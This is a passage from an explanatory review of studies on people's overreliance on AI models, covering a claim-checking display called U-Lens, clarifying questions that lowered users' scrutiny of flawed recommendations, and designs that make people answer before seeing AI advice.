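| Checks spent on correct statements, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
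| Correct judgments after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 3.9 |

The difference in correct judgments was not statistically significant. U-Lens clearly helped people find errors to check, but it may not have helped them decide what was true. The researchers had also avoided nearly flawless texts. In a text with one error, at least four of five separate checks would land on correct statements, regardless of which display people used.

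This is also one of the few tests of specific advice on how to check. Participants followed the main suggestion in 43 of 90 checks, and several said the advice helped them phrase a question or a search. The advice helped most on unfamiliar topics. One participant said they had not known what was worth checking in an astronomy text, while another found the simple labels sufficient for dates and names.

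The extra information also had drawbacks. Eight of the 18 participants complained of too much or overlapping explanation, and six worried that jumping between marked items would break up their reading or make them miss other content. One said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked. Users may therefore be less likely to check an error the tool misses than they would be without the tool.

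### Questions before the answer

When an assistant is unsure because the user has left something out, it can ask a question instead of hedging. For example, asking whether the labetalol patient has asthma could prevent a dangerous answer that no citation or confidence figure would expose. But answering the assistant's questions can make users less careful with its reply.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock, each with a list of requirements. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before seeing a recommendation. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that fit the answer but would arrive a week after the deadline.

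| | No questions | Two questions first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied but did not trust the assistant more in general. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the plan that a question had covered (60%) than in a part that no question had covered (43%). Similarly, if the assistant asks a patient about other medicines, the patient might assume that it has dealt with everything to do with medicines.

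Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the error rate and the stakes. If 90 of 100 recommendations were correct, people who answered questions would accept about 13 more correct ones and one more faulty one. That is worthwhile for a smart lock but may not be for a drug. The gain is also uncertain because people may have rejected correct plans that didn't suit them. The questions made plans fit people's preferences, which could explain part of the higher acceptance. Zheng and colleagues compared questions with no questions, so their results don't show whether questions work better than hedges.

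Their pilot study shows how hard the labetalol patient's task is. Each of 21 people reviewed one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and one that contradicted its source. Six noticed the broken requirement, but only one noticed the factual error.

### Making people answer first

Some designs slow people down before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these in *To Trust or to Think*, using decisions about healthier meals. In one design, people made their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third they had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the least favorable ratings to the ones that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so these designs may help least the users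 who are least inclined to check.

Answering first doesn't always protect people from bad advice. All the students in the database course wrote their own answer before consulting the tutor, and their average score still fell. Their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. The study had no group that skipped this step, so it can't show whether scores would have fallen further without it.

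The step also suits some questions better than others. A student can attempt a database problem, but a patient who guesses a dose of labetalol learns nothing from the guess and might become attached to it. An assistant could instead ask the patient to type the starting dose from the label before it shows its own figure. This takes a minute or two, requires no medical knowledge, and lets the patient see 100 mg and 500 mg side by side before taking a tablet.
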